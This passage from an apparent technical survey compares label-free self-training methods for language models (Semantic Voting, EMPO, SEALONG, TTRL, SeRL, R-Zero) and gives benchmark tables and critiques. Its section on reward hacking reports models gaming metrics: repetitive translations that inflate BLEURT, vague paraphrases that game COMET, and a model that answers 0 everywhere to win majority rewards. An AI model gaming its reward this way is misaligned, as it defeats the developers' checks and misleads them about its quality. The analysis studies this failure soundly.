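Semantic Voting beat self-judging for every model. Its main advantage was avoiding the breakdowns of the other two methods. On news summaries, self-judging cut Llama 8B's score on a word-overlap measure from 20.7 to 0.1, while Semantic Voting left it almost unchanged. Semantic Voting's gains for this model, the strongest of the six before training, were small on every task. Some of the larger gains for other models may come from learning to produce usable output, since two of the Qwen models could not write a valid summary for some of the tests.

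To test whether the scores were informative, Jiang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected outputs. Training on the reversed pairs made models worse in nearly all cases, so the gains can't come from training on pairs regardless of which output is preferred. Building the pairs took between 0.1% and 5% of the time the other two methods needed.

The choice of embedding model mattered little for Qwen 1.5B, whose average BLEU score ended between 17.8 and 18.5 with all four embedding models tested. For Llama 1B, the scores ranged from 3.5, slightly below the untrained model's, to 5.1. Its outputs were more scattered, so the ranking depended more on how each embedding model measured similarity.

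### Rewarding groups of answers with the same meaning

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced EMPO (Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization), which uses agreement in meaning as a reward for reinforcement learning. EMPO groups a question's rollouts by the meaning of their final answers and rewards each rollout by the fraction of the question's rollouts that are in its group. This reward is the MBR score when the utility is 1 for two answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise. EMPO groups mathematics answers with text-matching rules and uses a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to compare answers in other subjects.

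In the restaurant problem, rollouts that end in $108 receive 0.625, those that end in $96 receive 0.25, and the one that ends in $100 receives 0.125. The average is 0.469, so only $108 becomes more likely, and $100 loses more than $96. For a model that gives answers of meaning *c* with probability *p*, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\sum_c p_c^{\,2},$$

which is the chance that two independent outputs agree. It reaches its maximum of 1 when every output gives the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues recognised this danger. They skip questions on which the answers are very scattered, because the labels are unreliable, and questions on which they nearly all agree, to avoid making the model overconfident.

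On five mathematics tests, EMPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% for reinforcement learning with true answers. For other subjects, Zhang and colleagues trained on 18,000 free-form questions and tested on the multiple-choice MMLU-Pro:

| Qwen2.5 base model | Untrained | Untrained, with five worked examples in the prompt | EMPO | Training with true answers |
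|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 6.8% | 35.3% | 34.1% | 35.2% |
| 7B | 32.1% | 46.8% | 50.1% | 54.5% |
| 14B | 32.7% | 51.4% | 58.8% | 59.6% |

Much of the apparent gain is available without training. Five worked examples helped the 3B model more than EMPO did and gave the 7B model over 80% of EMPO's improvement. EMPO scored 3.3 points higher than the worked examples with the 7B model and 7.4 points higher with the 14B model. The untrained 3B model scored below 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten options, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer.

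Jiang and colleagues also compared EMPO's reward on translation with using average similarity as the reward. The two performed about equally well on average, but results varied more between runs with the similarity reward. They suspect that a continuous score ranks many pairs of outputs wrongly, whereas EMPO treats all outputs in a group as equally good.

### When training exploits the utility

A model can learn to score well on a metric without writing better text, a problem called reward hacking. Yang and colleagues saw this when they lowered *β*, the setting in DPO that limits how far the model moves from its starting point. The table shows results for the translation version of BLOOMZ on Chinese–English news.

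| *β* | BLEURT (the utility) | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.3 | 77.0 | 16.4 |
| 0.1 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 64.0 | 76.1 | 14.3 |
| 0.7 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 16.4 |
| 0.9 | 61.8 | 77.9 | 17.6 |

With the loosest limit, BLEURT rose by 4.2 points while the other two measures fell sharply. Yang and colleagues noticed that low values of *β* led to repetitive translations, which score much lower on BLEU and COMET. A user with no human translations to compare against could easily miss the repetition.

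Finkelstein and colleagues found a milder form of the problem. After they fine-tuned their model on 30,000 translations chosen by MBR with BLEURT, using the same method at test time lowered its COMET20 score from 58.02 to 55.21. Choosing among the same model's translations with a different metric raised the score to 60.03. They concluded that using BLEURT to select both the training data and the final translation overfits to BLEURT.

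Newer metrics still have this problem. *Mending the Holes* (2026) collects cases where MetricX misjudges translations and links them to reward hacking in reinforcement learning. In *Translation with Thought* (2026), training on a COMET-type metric alone kept the reward high while BLEU fell quickly, because the model wrote vague paraphrases or copied words from the source text. When the reward combined COMET with BLEU, both scores improved for a 7B and a 14B model.

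Those rewards rate each translation directly, so they don't test MBR. MBR may offer some protection at first, since an odd translation will not resemble the model's other outputs, but that protection weakens once training has made odd translations common. The combined reward also needs human translations to compute BLEU, so it can't solve the problem when training uses only source sentences.

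## Long-context questions: SEALONG

SEALONG uses MBR scores to train models on questions about long inputs that contain several documents. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve in Long-context Reasoning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. At the time, leading models could find a single planted fact in a long text almost every time but did much worse when a question required combining several facts. Training data for such questions came from human annotators or stronger models such as GPT-4, and Li and colleagues wanted to avoid using either.

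Duan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Chunks as Arms*, give an example of such a question: which province borders the province that contains Lago District? One passage places Lago District in Niassa Province, Mozambique. Another mentions a nature reserve that lies in both Niassa and Cabo Delgado. To reach the answer, Cabo Delgado, the model has to find both passages among many irrelevant ones. The question comes from MuSiQue, a set of two- to four-step questions about Wikipedia articles.

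### Correct answers among many samples

Li and colleagues first tested Llama-3.1-8B, without further training, on MuSiQue and two similar tests, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. Plan-and-solve prompting, which asks the model to make a plan and then carry it out, raised its average score from 51.5% to 65.2%. When they sampled 128 outputs per question, over 90% of questions had at least one correct output.

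The 90% figure probably overstates how often the model worked out the answer. The researchers counted an output as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it, a measure called substring exact match. If a question asks which of two films came out first, any output that names both films counts as correct. Taking the best of 128 outputs also gives the model many chances to mention the answer by luck.

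### How SEALONG builds its pairs

The method has five steps:

1. Take a MuSiQue training question, without its answer, and the documents it draws on. Mix in random unrelated documents until the input reaches a randomly chosen length between 4,000 and 31,000 tokens.
2. Sample 32 outputs at temperature 0.7 with plan-and-solve prompting.
3. Convert each output to an embedding and score it by its average similarity to the samples.
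4. Take the output with the highest score as preferred, and a random low-scoring output as rejected.
5. Do this for 2,048 questions and make one training pass over the results.

A simpler version uses only the preferred outputs for supervised fine-tuning. Both versions give every question equal weight, even if its samples disagree widely, whereas ScPO drops such questions or gives them less weight. SEALONG still depends on some human work, because people prepared the MuSiQue questions and linked them to the relevant documents. These links ensure that each input contains the facts needed for the answer.

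### The ORPO loss

For preference training, Li and colleagues used ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in 2024. For an input *x*, a preferred output *y*⁺ and a rejected output *y*⁻, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\frac{1}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\beta\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

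$$\text{odds}_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}.$$

The term before *β* is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which raises the probability of the preferred output. The term after it compares the odds of the two outputs and shrinks as the preferred one becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. *β* sets the second term's weight, which is 0.1 in SEALONG. Unlike DPO, ORPO needs no frozen reference copy of the model, which saves memory and computation.

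The probability of a whole output is close to zero, so implementations usually compute the odds from an average probability per token. If this average is 0.80 for the preferred output and 0.75 for the rejected one, the odds are 4 and 3, and *σ* is 4/7. The comparison term is 0.56, or 0.056 after weighting, while the fine-tuning term is 0.22. The update here pushes the preferred output up about seven times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down.

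### What the models gained

The table shows substring exact match, in percent, before and after training with ORPO. The models never trained on the test questions.

| Test | Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper (one research paper) | 200 | 29.0 → 32.5 | 21.0 → 26.0 | 21.0 → 24.0 |
| MultiFieldQA (one document) | 150 | 29.3 → 31.3 | 28.0 → 29.3 | 32.0 → 30.0 |
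| HotpotQA | 200 | 64.0 → 68.0 | 70.5 → 72.5 | 73.0 → 75.0 |
| MuSiQue | 200 | 49.5 → 58.5 | 48.0 → 51.5 | 52.0 → 57.0 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 200 | 82.0 → 84.5 | 77.5 → 79.5 | 83.0 → 87.5 |
| Average | | 50.8 → 55.0 | 49.0 → 51.8 | 52.2 → 54.7 |

The average gains were 4.2, 2.8 and 2.5 points. Llama gained most on MuSiQue, the source of the training questions, and an average of 3.0 points on the other four tests. Fine-tuning on the preferred outputs alone raised Llama's average to 52.4%, so more than half of its gain depended on the rejected outputs.

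With so few test questions, chance could account for part of these gains. A score near 50% on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.5 points, and the average over all five tests has a standard error of about 1.5. Both versions of a model answer the same questions, so their results should be correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, a gain would have to exceed about 3 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with about 4 points if the results were uncorrelated. Llama's gain exceeds 3 points, and the two Qwen gains fall just short. Still, 14 of the 15 individual scores rose, which would be unlikely if training had no effect. Llama's 0.6-point lead over GPT-4o after training, which Li and colleagues highlight, is well within the margin of error.

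As with LMSI, the trained model achieved most of the benefit of selecting among samples with a single output. The trained Llama averaged 70.3% on the three multi-document tests, while MBR selection from the untrained model's outputs gave 70.5% with 16 samples and 72.3% with 128.

Longer outputs don't explain the gains. Llama's average output grew only from 289 to 295 tokens, and Qwen-2.5-7B's shrank from 375 to 371. Both models also kept their average scores on six short-input tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, at 69.6% for Llama and 74.1% for Qwen.

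### SEALONG against data from people and stronger models

Li and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 2,000 examples from each of several other datasets. The table shows those built for long inputs:

| Training data | Who wrote the answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.8% |
| LongAlpaca | People and Claude | 35.6% |
| LongMIT | Qwen2-72B | 41.7% |
| LongReward, fine-tuning | GLM-4 | 47.4% |
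| LongAlign | Claude | 48.7% |
| LongReward, preference pairs | GLM-4 | 50.9% |
| SEALONG's questions and documents | GPT-4o | 50.9% |
| SEALONG, fine-tuning | Llama itself | 52.4% |
| SEALONG, preference pairs | Llama itself | 55.0% |

Most of the other datasets made the model worse. Li and colleagues suggest that low-quality data can harm a model that already handles long inputs well, but the scoring method may also explain part of the drop, because shorter outputs have fewer chances to contain the reference answer. When Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) repeated some of this training in *LongFaith*, the model fine-tuned on LongAlpaca produced outputs less than half as long as those of the model fine-tuned on SEALONG data.

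The comparison with GPT-4o is the most informative because the questions and documents were the same. Llama scored 1.5 points higher after fine-tuning on its own selected outputs than on GPT-4o's, but that difference is too small to show which source is better.

### Choosing a similarity measure

Li and colleagues compared scoring rules by sampling 16 outputs per question from the untrained Llama and measuring how often each rule's top-scoring output contained the answer.

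| How the output was chosen | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 64.0% | 49.5% | 82.0% | 65.2% |
| At random | 61.0% | 50.5% | 79.5% | 63.7% |
| Model rates each output from 1 to 5 | 64.0% | 51.5% | 83.0% | 66.2% |
| MBR, model judges whether two answers match | 63.5% | 51.5% | 84.5% | 66.5% |
| MBR with BERTScore | 67.5% | 50.0% | 86.5% | 68.0% |
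| MBR with ROUGE | 66.5% | 53.5% | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| MBR with embeddings | 67.5% | 56.0% | 88.0% | 70.5% |

Embeddings did best, although their 2.2-point lead over ROUGE is uncertain with 600 questions. Wu and colleagues, however, had found that choosing by whole-answer embeddings was worse than greedy decoding on open-ended requests. Embeddings may work better on long-context questions because outputs that rely on different documents mention different people and places, and embeddings easily capture those differences.

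SEALONG's labels also depend on a separately trained embedding model, jina-embeddings-v3. Replacing the embeddings with word overlap, measured by ROUGE, still gave about 60% of their improvement over greedy decoding, so some of the signal doesn't require an outside model.

When the model judges whether two outputs give the same answer, the average judgement estimates vote share. This version of majority voting did little better than greedy decoding, perhaps because the 8B model often misjudged the pairs. Li and colleagues did not test an ordinary vote on extracted final answers, even though MuSiQue's answers are mostly short names and dates. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much SEALONG gains from comparing whole lines of reasoning.

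Increasing the number of samples per question from 8 to 32 steadily improved the trained model, but beyond 32 the gains diminished on every test except MuSiQue. About 1,000 training questions gave nearly the full benefit, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that SEALONG brings out an existing ability instead of teaching a new one.

With 128 samples, over 90% of MuSiQue questions had at least one output that contained the answer, but MBR picked such an output for only 61.0% of questions. As with voting, more samples don't help if the typical output is wrong.

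### Is correct reasoning more alike?

SEALONG assumes that correct outputs resemble one another because they follow similar plans and use the same passages, while incorrect outputs differ from one another. The selection results only partly support this. If the training questions were about as hard as MuSiQue's test questions, roughly 40% of the preferred outputs used to train Llama were wrong.

Even if correct outputs are more alike, they may not score highest. Let *p* be the share of samples that are correct. Let *s* be the average similarity between two outputs, with subscript *cc* if both are correct, *ww* if both are wrong and *cw* if only one is correct. A correct output has an average score of *p s*₍cc₎ + (1 − *p*) *s*₍cw₎, and a wrong one has *p s*₍cw₎ + (1 − *p*) *s*₍ww₎. Correct outputs therefore score higher on average when

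$$p\,(s_{cc}-s_{cw})>(1-p)\,(s_{ww}-s_{cw}).$$

Suppose 40% of the samples are correct, and the similarities are 0.90 between correct outputs, 0.80 between a correct and a wrong output, and 0.82 between wrong outputs. The left side is 0.040 and the right side is 0.012, so correct outputs score higher. If many of the wrong outputs make the same mistake and the similarity between wrong outputs rises to 0.88, the right side becomes 0.048. Wrong outputs then score higher because there are more of them, even though correct outputs are still more alike.

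Long inputs make shared mistakes more likely because models tend to overlook facts in certain positions. Byerly and Khashabi (2024), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, asked models which of 30 documents contained the answer to a question. In nearly 60% of cases where the right document came last, none of eight samples named it. In one example, seven of eight samples relied on the first document when the answer was in the last. SEALONG shuffles its documents, which varies where the relevant ones appear, but this can't correct a wrong majority on an individual question.

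Byerly and Khashabi also tested whether choosing among eight samples improves on greedy decoding. They used majority voting for multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o choose the best output for everything else. Only 3 of 56 comparisons showed a significant improvement. One was Llama-3.1-8B on MuSiQue, where the score rose by 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 8.4). SEALONG gained the most on this same combination, so its results there may not carry over to other models and tasks. However, Byerly and Khashabi did not test selection by embeddings.

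Because the embedding covers the whole text, a correct output can also score low if it is unusual. In the Lago District question, a correct output may become the rejected output if it is much shorter than the rest or finds the border in a different passage.

As in the bridge example, two nearly identical outputs can give different answers. Yang and colleagues describe a model trained on SEALONG data that was asked for the first elected president of a country, other than Hungary, to which many expelled French Jews moved. The model correctly identifies Poland and its president, Gabriel Narutowicz, but then misreads the question and answers with the Hungarian president János Áder. An output with the same steps that ended in Narutowicz would have a very similar embedding. Substring exact match would also count both outputs as correct, because both contain Narutowicz's name. Neither SEALONG's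 training signal nor its main test score therefore reliably detects this error.

### Later comparisons

LongFaith trains on reasoning that a model wrote after seeing the correct answer and the relevant documents. Yang and colleagues compared it with SEALONG on 1,500 questions from MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, using Llama-3.1-8B. The model averaged 77.7% substring exact match after training on SEALONG's preference data and 77.5% after training on LongFaith's. Without this training, it scored 73.1% or 75.7%, depending on the prompt.

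SEALONG scored 46.2% and LongFaith 64.6% on F1, which measures how closely the words of the final answer match the reference. The researchers took the final answer from the text after "The answer is", a phrase that LongFaith's training examples always include, so part of the F1 gap reflects formatting.

Duan and colleagues used SEALONG as a baseline on four models. They averaged results over five tests, three of which Li and colleagues had also used. Both measures are in percent:

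| Model | Contains the answer: untrained | SEALONG | F1: untrained | SEALONG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.2 | 33.6 | 41.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.0 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 26.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 40.6 | 40.3 | 39.6 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2 | 38.6 | 44.3 | 45.0 |

Only Qwen-2.5-7B gained clearly on substring exact match, and its F1 fell by 6.7 points. More of its outputs contained the correct answer, but its final answers matched the reference less closely. Llama gained an average of 1.1 points on the three shared tests, compared with 4.5 in the original study. The two studies used different prompts, so SEALONG's benefit may depend on the prompt.

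Duan and colleagues' own method, LongMab, learns which parts of a document lead to good outputs and builds its preference pairs from them. It raised Llama to 41.0% on substring exact match and 47.4% on F1, but it scores outputs against the true answers.

### Other ways to train without labels

Several later methods get their training signal from an easier version of the task rather than from agreement among samples. *LongPO* (2025) and *SoLoPO* (2025) build preference pairs from short and long versions of an input. According to *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model* (2026), the preferred outputs come from the short passage the question came from. This avoids many shared retrieval errors because the model doesn't have to search the whole input, but the relevant passage must be known in advance. SoLoPO also uses MuSiQue's true answers, so it needs labels.

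*SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the comparison of outputs with a vote on whether an answer is right. The model reads some of the documents and writes a question with a reference answer. It then answers the question eight times from a larger set of documents. For each answer, it judges eight times whether the meaning matches the reference. An answer receives a reward if the majority of these judgements are positive or if it passes a simple text match.

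SPELL raised Qwen-2.5-7B's average on six long-input tests from 38.2% to 47.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 40.1% to 44.5%. Without the vote, Qwen reached 44.0%, because the text match rejected correct answers that were worded differently. The model also learns to judge by agreeing with its own majority, so a wrong majority can train it to judge incorrectly. To limit this, SPELL favours training cases in which the vote and the text match agree. Removing that safeguard lowered the score by 1.5 points.

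*LongZero* (Wan and Chen, 2026) needs no vote because it fixes the answer before the long text exists. The model invents a small fictional world and writes a question, its answer and the supporting facts. It then spreads the facts over eight long documents, along with misleading ones, and a program checks that the answer still appears in the text. Errors can remain, for example when two documents contradict each other. Repeated sampling helps filter these out, because the model often fails such questions every time and LongZero keeps only questions that the model answers correctly in some samples but not all. These made up 17.7% of the questions for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 13.1% for Qwen3-8B.

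Wan and Chen combined these questions with a task that requires finding one passage in a long conversation, then trained two models on the combination with reinforcement learning. Average scores on five tests rose from 54.7% to 57.4% for the 4B model and from 44.6% to 45.7% for the 8B model. Both averages were slightly higher than those from training on questions built from existing documents. Wan and Chen did not compare LongZero with SEALONG.

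## Majority answers as rewards recomputed during training: TTRL

Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL) takes a new majority vote at every training step, so a question's label can change as the model changes, whereas LongZero fixes each answer before training starts. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on a test's questions, without the answers, and then scored them on the same questions.

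### One training step

1. Sample 64 rollouts for a question from the current model.
2. Find the majority answer.
3. Keep 32 of the rollouts for training. Each receives a reward of 1 if it ends in the majority answer and 0 otherwise.
4. Update the model so that rollouts with above-average rewards become more likely.
5. Return to step 1 with the updated model.

Zuo and colleagues made 10 passes through MATH-500, 30 through the 83 AMC problems and 80 through AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

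For the update they used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout with the others for the same question. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TTVS*, give the formula for a rollout's advantage, the number that decides how strongly the update pushes it up or down:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\delta}.$$

Here *G* is the number of rollouts, *r* is the reward, and *δ* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model's probabilities.

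In the restaurant problem, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.484. Dividing by it turns the earlier differences from the mean, 0.375 and −0.625, into advantages of 0.77 for each rollout that ends in $108 and −1.29 for each of the others. The same calculation for other vote counts gives:

| Votes for the top answer, out of 8 | Advantage of each agreeing rollout | Advantage of each disagreeing rollout |
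|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

A unanimous vote produces no update. Each rollout that gives the winning answer gets a larger update when that answer has two votes out of eight than when it has five, although the two-vote label is less reliable. Yu, He and colleagues found in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that answers with moderate agreement cause most of the errors in the rewards, and that GRPO's comparison within the group can amplify these errors.

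Each update favours the answer currently in the lead, making it more likely to win the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* shows an example in which a popular wrong answer's vote share grows from round to round. A question's wrong label is most likely to become right when training on other questions improves the model's reasoning on that one. TTRL can then use the corrected label, whereas a method that voted only once would keep the old one. Training can change the population majority for better or worse, which extra rollouts cannot do.

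### Why rewards can be more accurate than labels

A wrong label doesn't make every reward wrong. Rollouts that end in some other wrong answer still receive 0, which is what the answer key would have given them. Only two groups get the wrong reward: rollouts that match the wrong label and receive 1, and correct rollouts that receive 0. If *q* is the share of rollouts that match the wrong label and *p* is the share that are correct, the reward accuracy on that question is

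$$1-p-q.$$

When the label is right, every reward is right too. Here are two ways in which eight rollouts for the restaurant problem could produce the wrong label, $96:

| | Scattered errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that end in $108 (correct) | 1 | 2 |
| Rollouts that end in $96 (the label) | 2 | 6 |
| Rollouts that end in other amounts | 5, all different | 0 |
| Rollouts with the right reward | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

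The argument therefore depends on wrong answers differing from one another and on correct answers being rare on the questions with wrong labels. With only two possible answers, neither condition can help, because every rollout on those questions is either correct or matches the wrong label.

Zuo and colleagues call these accidentally correct zeros "lucky hits" and use them to explain why TTRL works on AIME 2024. When they began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's answers were very scattered, and the most common one received 16.6% of the votes on average.

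The 92% reward accuracy is only slightly better than the roughly 87% that would have come from giving every rollout a reward of 0, since 12.9% of the model's samples were correct before training. Those all-zero rewards would have taught the model nothing. The rewards of 1 matter more because they determine which answers become more likely. If 16.6% of rollouts received a 1 and 8% of all rollouts received the wrong reward, up to about half of the 1s could have gone to wrong answers. In the scattered example above, both positive rewards go to $96, and the one correct rollout becomes less likely.

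Scattered wrong answers may still help in another way, by keeping training from consistently rewarding any one of them. When no wrong answer is much more popular than the rest, different ones can win successive votes, whereas on questions with correct labels, training rewards the same answer each time.

### What the models gained

The table shows single-sample accuracy, in percent, before and after TTRL. Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model for each test.

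| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
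| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains on mathematics are large and appear to be repeatable. PRIME-RL's *TTRL* (2025), the project's code repository, reports greedy scores of 43.3%, 43.3% and 46.7% in three further runs on AIME 2024 (13, 13 and 14 of the 30 problems). On GPQA Diamond, the changes range from −1.4 to +4.9 points. The lucky-hit argument relies on wrong answers differing from one another, so it is weakest on multiple-choice questions like these, which have few possible wrong answers.

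Like LMSI, TTRL can raise a model's accuracy above that of its majority vote before training. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's single-sample accuracy after TTRL was more than 20 points higher than its 16-vote accuracy beforehand, and its voted accuracy also rose during training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat its original 64-vote accuracy on every test where Zuo and colleagues made the comparison.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* tracks individual problems and argues that most of TTRL's gains come from making the model more consistent on problems it could already solve. Problems that went from correct to incorrect outnumbered those that the model truly learned. But consistency alone can't explain the rise in voted accuracy on AMC, since some majority answers must have changed from wrong to right.

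Part of the improvement on MATH-500 probably has little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the test's five difficulty levels:

| Level | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% → 71.2% | 2,339 → 624 |
| 2 | 33.0% → 76.2% | 2,125 → 614 |
| 3 | 36.3% → 76.3% | 2,121 → 672 |
| 4 | 32.5% → 58.7% | 1,775 → 784 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% → 39.2% | 1,751 → 985 |

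The untrained model did worse on the easiest problems than on levels 2 to 4, and its outputs were longest on the easiest problems, with a limit of 3,072 tokens. It probably failed many of these problems by rambling without giving a readable final answer. A reward for matching the majority would correct this quickly, because an output with no answer rarely matches.

Ordinary instruction tuning also corrects formatting. Qwen's instruction-tuned version of the 7B model scores 83.6% on MATH-500 with greedy decoding, while the base model scores 84.2% after TTRL. On AIME 2024, however, the instruction-tuned version scores 16.7% and the TTRL model 43.3%, a difference of eight problems that better formatting is unlikely to explain.

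### Voted labels against true labels

Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with rewards based on the real answers. Its accuracy followed nearly the same curve as with majority answers. This comparison covers one model on a test where the majority is usually right, so it doesn't show that wrong labels would be equally harmless on AIME or GPQA Diamond.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *SeRL* without training on the test questions. They trained two models for one round of reinforcement learning on the 7,500 questions in the MATH training set, using either true or voted answers. The table shows greedy accuracy on MATH-500 and on TabMWP, a set of word problems with tables.

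| Rewards | Llama-3.2-3B: MATH-500 | TabMWP | Qwen-2.5-7B: MATH-500 | TabMWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.6% | 46.4% | 74.2% | 75.5% |
| True answers | 49.7% | 69.9% | 74.8% | 72.7% |
| Voted answers | 49.8% | 72.4% | 75.4% | 74.5% |

Training on voted answers worked as well as training on true ones, both here and on three other mathematics tests. But true answers added only 2.1 and 0.6 points on MATH-500. Since even perfect labels helped so little, we can't learn much from these runs about the harm from wrong labels.

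### Training on the test questions

TTRL trains a model on the test questions many times, without their answers, before scoring it on them. Its results show how well a model can do on a fixed batch of questions if it can train on them first, which is useful to someone who has such a batch but no answers. The results are weaker evidence of skill on new questions, and comparisons with models that were not trained on the test questions are uneven.

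Results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct suggest that the choice of training questions matters. Zuo and colleagues raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 43.9% to 61.6% by training on the 500 test questions themselves. Fang and colleagues used the same kind of reward on 7,500 other MATH questions and raised it only from 47.6% to 49.8%. The two experiments also differ in algorithm, number of passes and scoring method, so the training questions may not account for the whole gap. When TTRL was used as a baseline for U-OPSD, it barely changed average accuracy.

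There is some evidence that the gains transfer. After training on one test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved substantially on the others that Zuo and colleagues tried. It hadn't practised on those questions, so it must have learned something general, though this could simply be how to finish its answers.

### Where TTRL failed

On AIME 2024, Mistral-Nemo got 0.8% of samples right before training and none after. Zuo and colleagues conclude that TTRL fails when the model has too little knowledge of the task. The gains on MATH-500 fit this explanation, falling from 45 points on the easiest level to 17 on the hardest.

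Some runs on AIME 2024 also failed because of a poor choice of temperature or batch size, which left the model's answers as uncertain late in training as at the start. A user could detect this without an answer key by measuring the uncertainty of the outputs. The opposite failure, in which the model grows more certain of wrong answers, is harder to detect. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence consistently produce early gains followed by a decline.

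### SeRL: writing new questions from a small set

Fang and colleagues' main method, SeRL, is for cases where even questions are scarce. It starts with 500 questions from the MATH training set. At each training step, the model generates new questions from a few of these and some it generated recently. It then answers each new question several times, and the majority answer supplies the rewards.

A filter removes questions that closely resemble earlier ones, mention pictures, or are unusually long or short. Like EMPO, it also removes questions whose answers agree too little or too much.

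Over three rounds, Llama-3.2-3B rose from 47.6% to 52.6% on MATH-500, and Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 74.2% to 75.8%. Both models ended with higher scores than they reached when trained on 7,500 labelled questions, but that training lasted only one round. On MMLU-Pro, they gained 1.1 and 0.1 points respectively.

Without the limits on vote share, Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 11.6% while its average reward kept rising. The model had learned to end every solution with the answer 0, often after correct reasoning. On very hard questions its answers varied, so trying to solve them earned little reward. But if every rollout gives the answer 0, that is the majority answer and every rollout receives the full reward.

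With SeRL, the accuracy of a 16-sample majority vote on MATH-500 stopped rising over the rounds for both models, unlike in the TTRL run on AMC. Fang and colleagues infer that SeRL mostly teaches a model to get in one attempt the answers it could already get by voting.

### R-Zero: rewarding questions that split the vote

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with no questions. It makes two copies of one model. The Challenger writes questions, and the Solver answers them and learns from its own majority answers. The two take turns training.

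SeRL only filters the questions, whereas R-Zero trains the Challenger to write ones that the Solver finds uncertain. If *v* is the vote share of the Solver's top answer, the Challenger's reward for uncertainty is

$$r=1-2\left|v-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

as *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) describes it. The reward is 1 when the top answer has half the votes and 0 when the vote is unanimous. The restaurant problem, with a vote share of 0.625, would earn 0.75. A separate penalty discourages the Challenger from repeating itself.

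Questions like these give the Solver room to improve, but the majority answer is also less reliable on them. A split vote can mean that a question is challenging, ambiguous or unanswerable, and the formula rewards all three equally. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* makes the related objection that, for models that use tools, uncertainty measures how confused the Solver is but not whether it would learn anything useful from the question.

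R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base by 6.49 points on mathematics tests and 7.54 on general reasoning. VentureBeat reports that the accuracy of its majority-vote labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, as the Challenger's questions became harder. Newly written questions have no answer key, so the researchers checked the labels against a stronger model, which can also be wrong. Even allowing for that model's errors, roughly a third of the labels in the third round were probably incorrect. As long as the Challenger succeeds at its task, it will keep giving the Solver questions that the vote often gets wrong.

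*J-Zero* (2026) keeps the Challenger and the Solver but replaces the vote with a Judge, a third model trained alongside them. This extends the approach to tasks without short answers that can be counted, but makes it depend on the Judge's scores.

### TTVS: rewording the test questions

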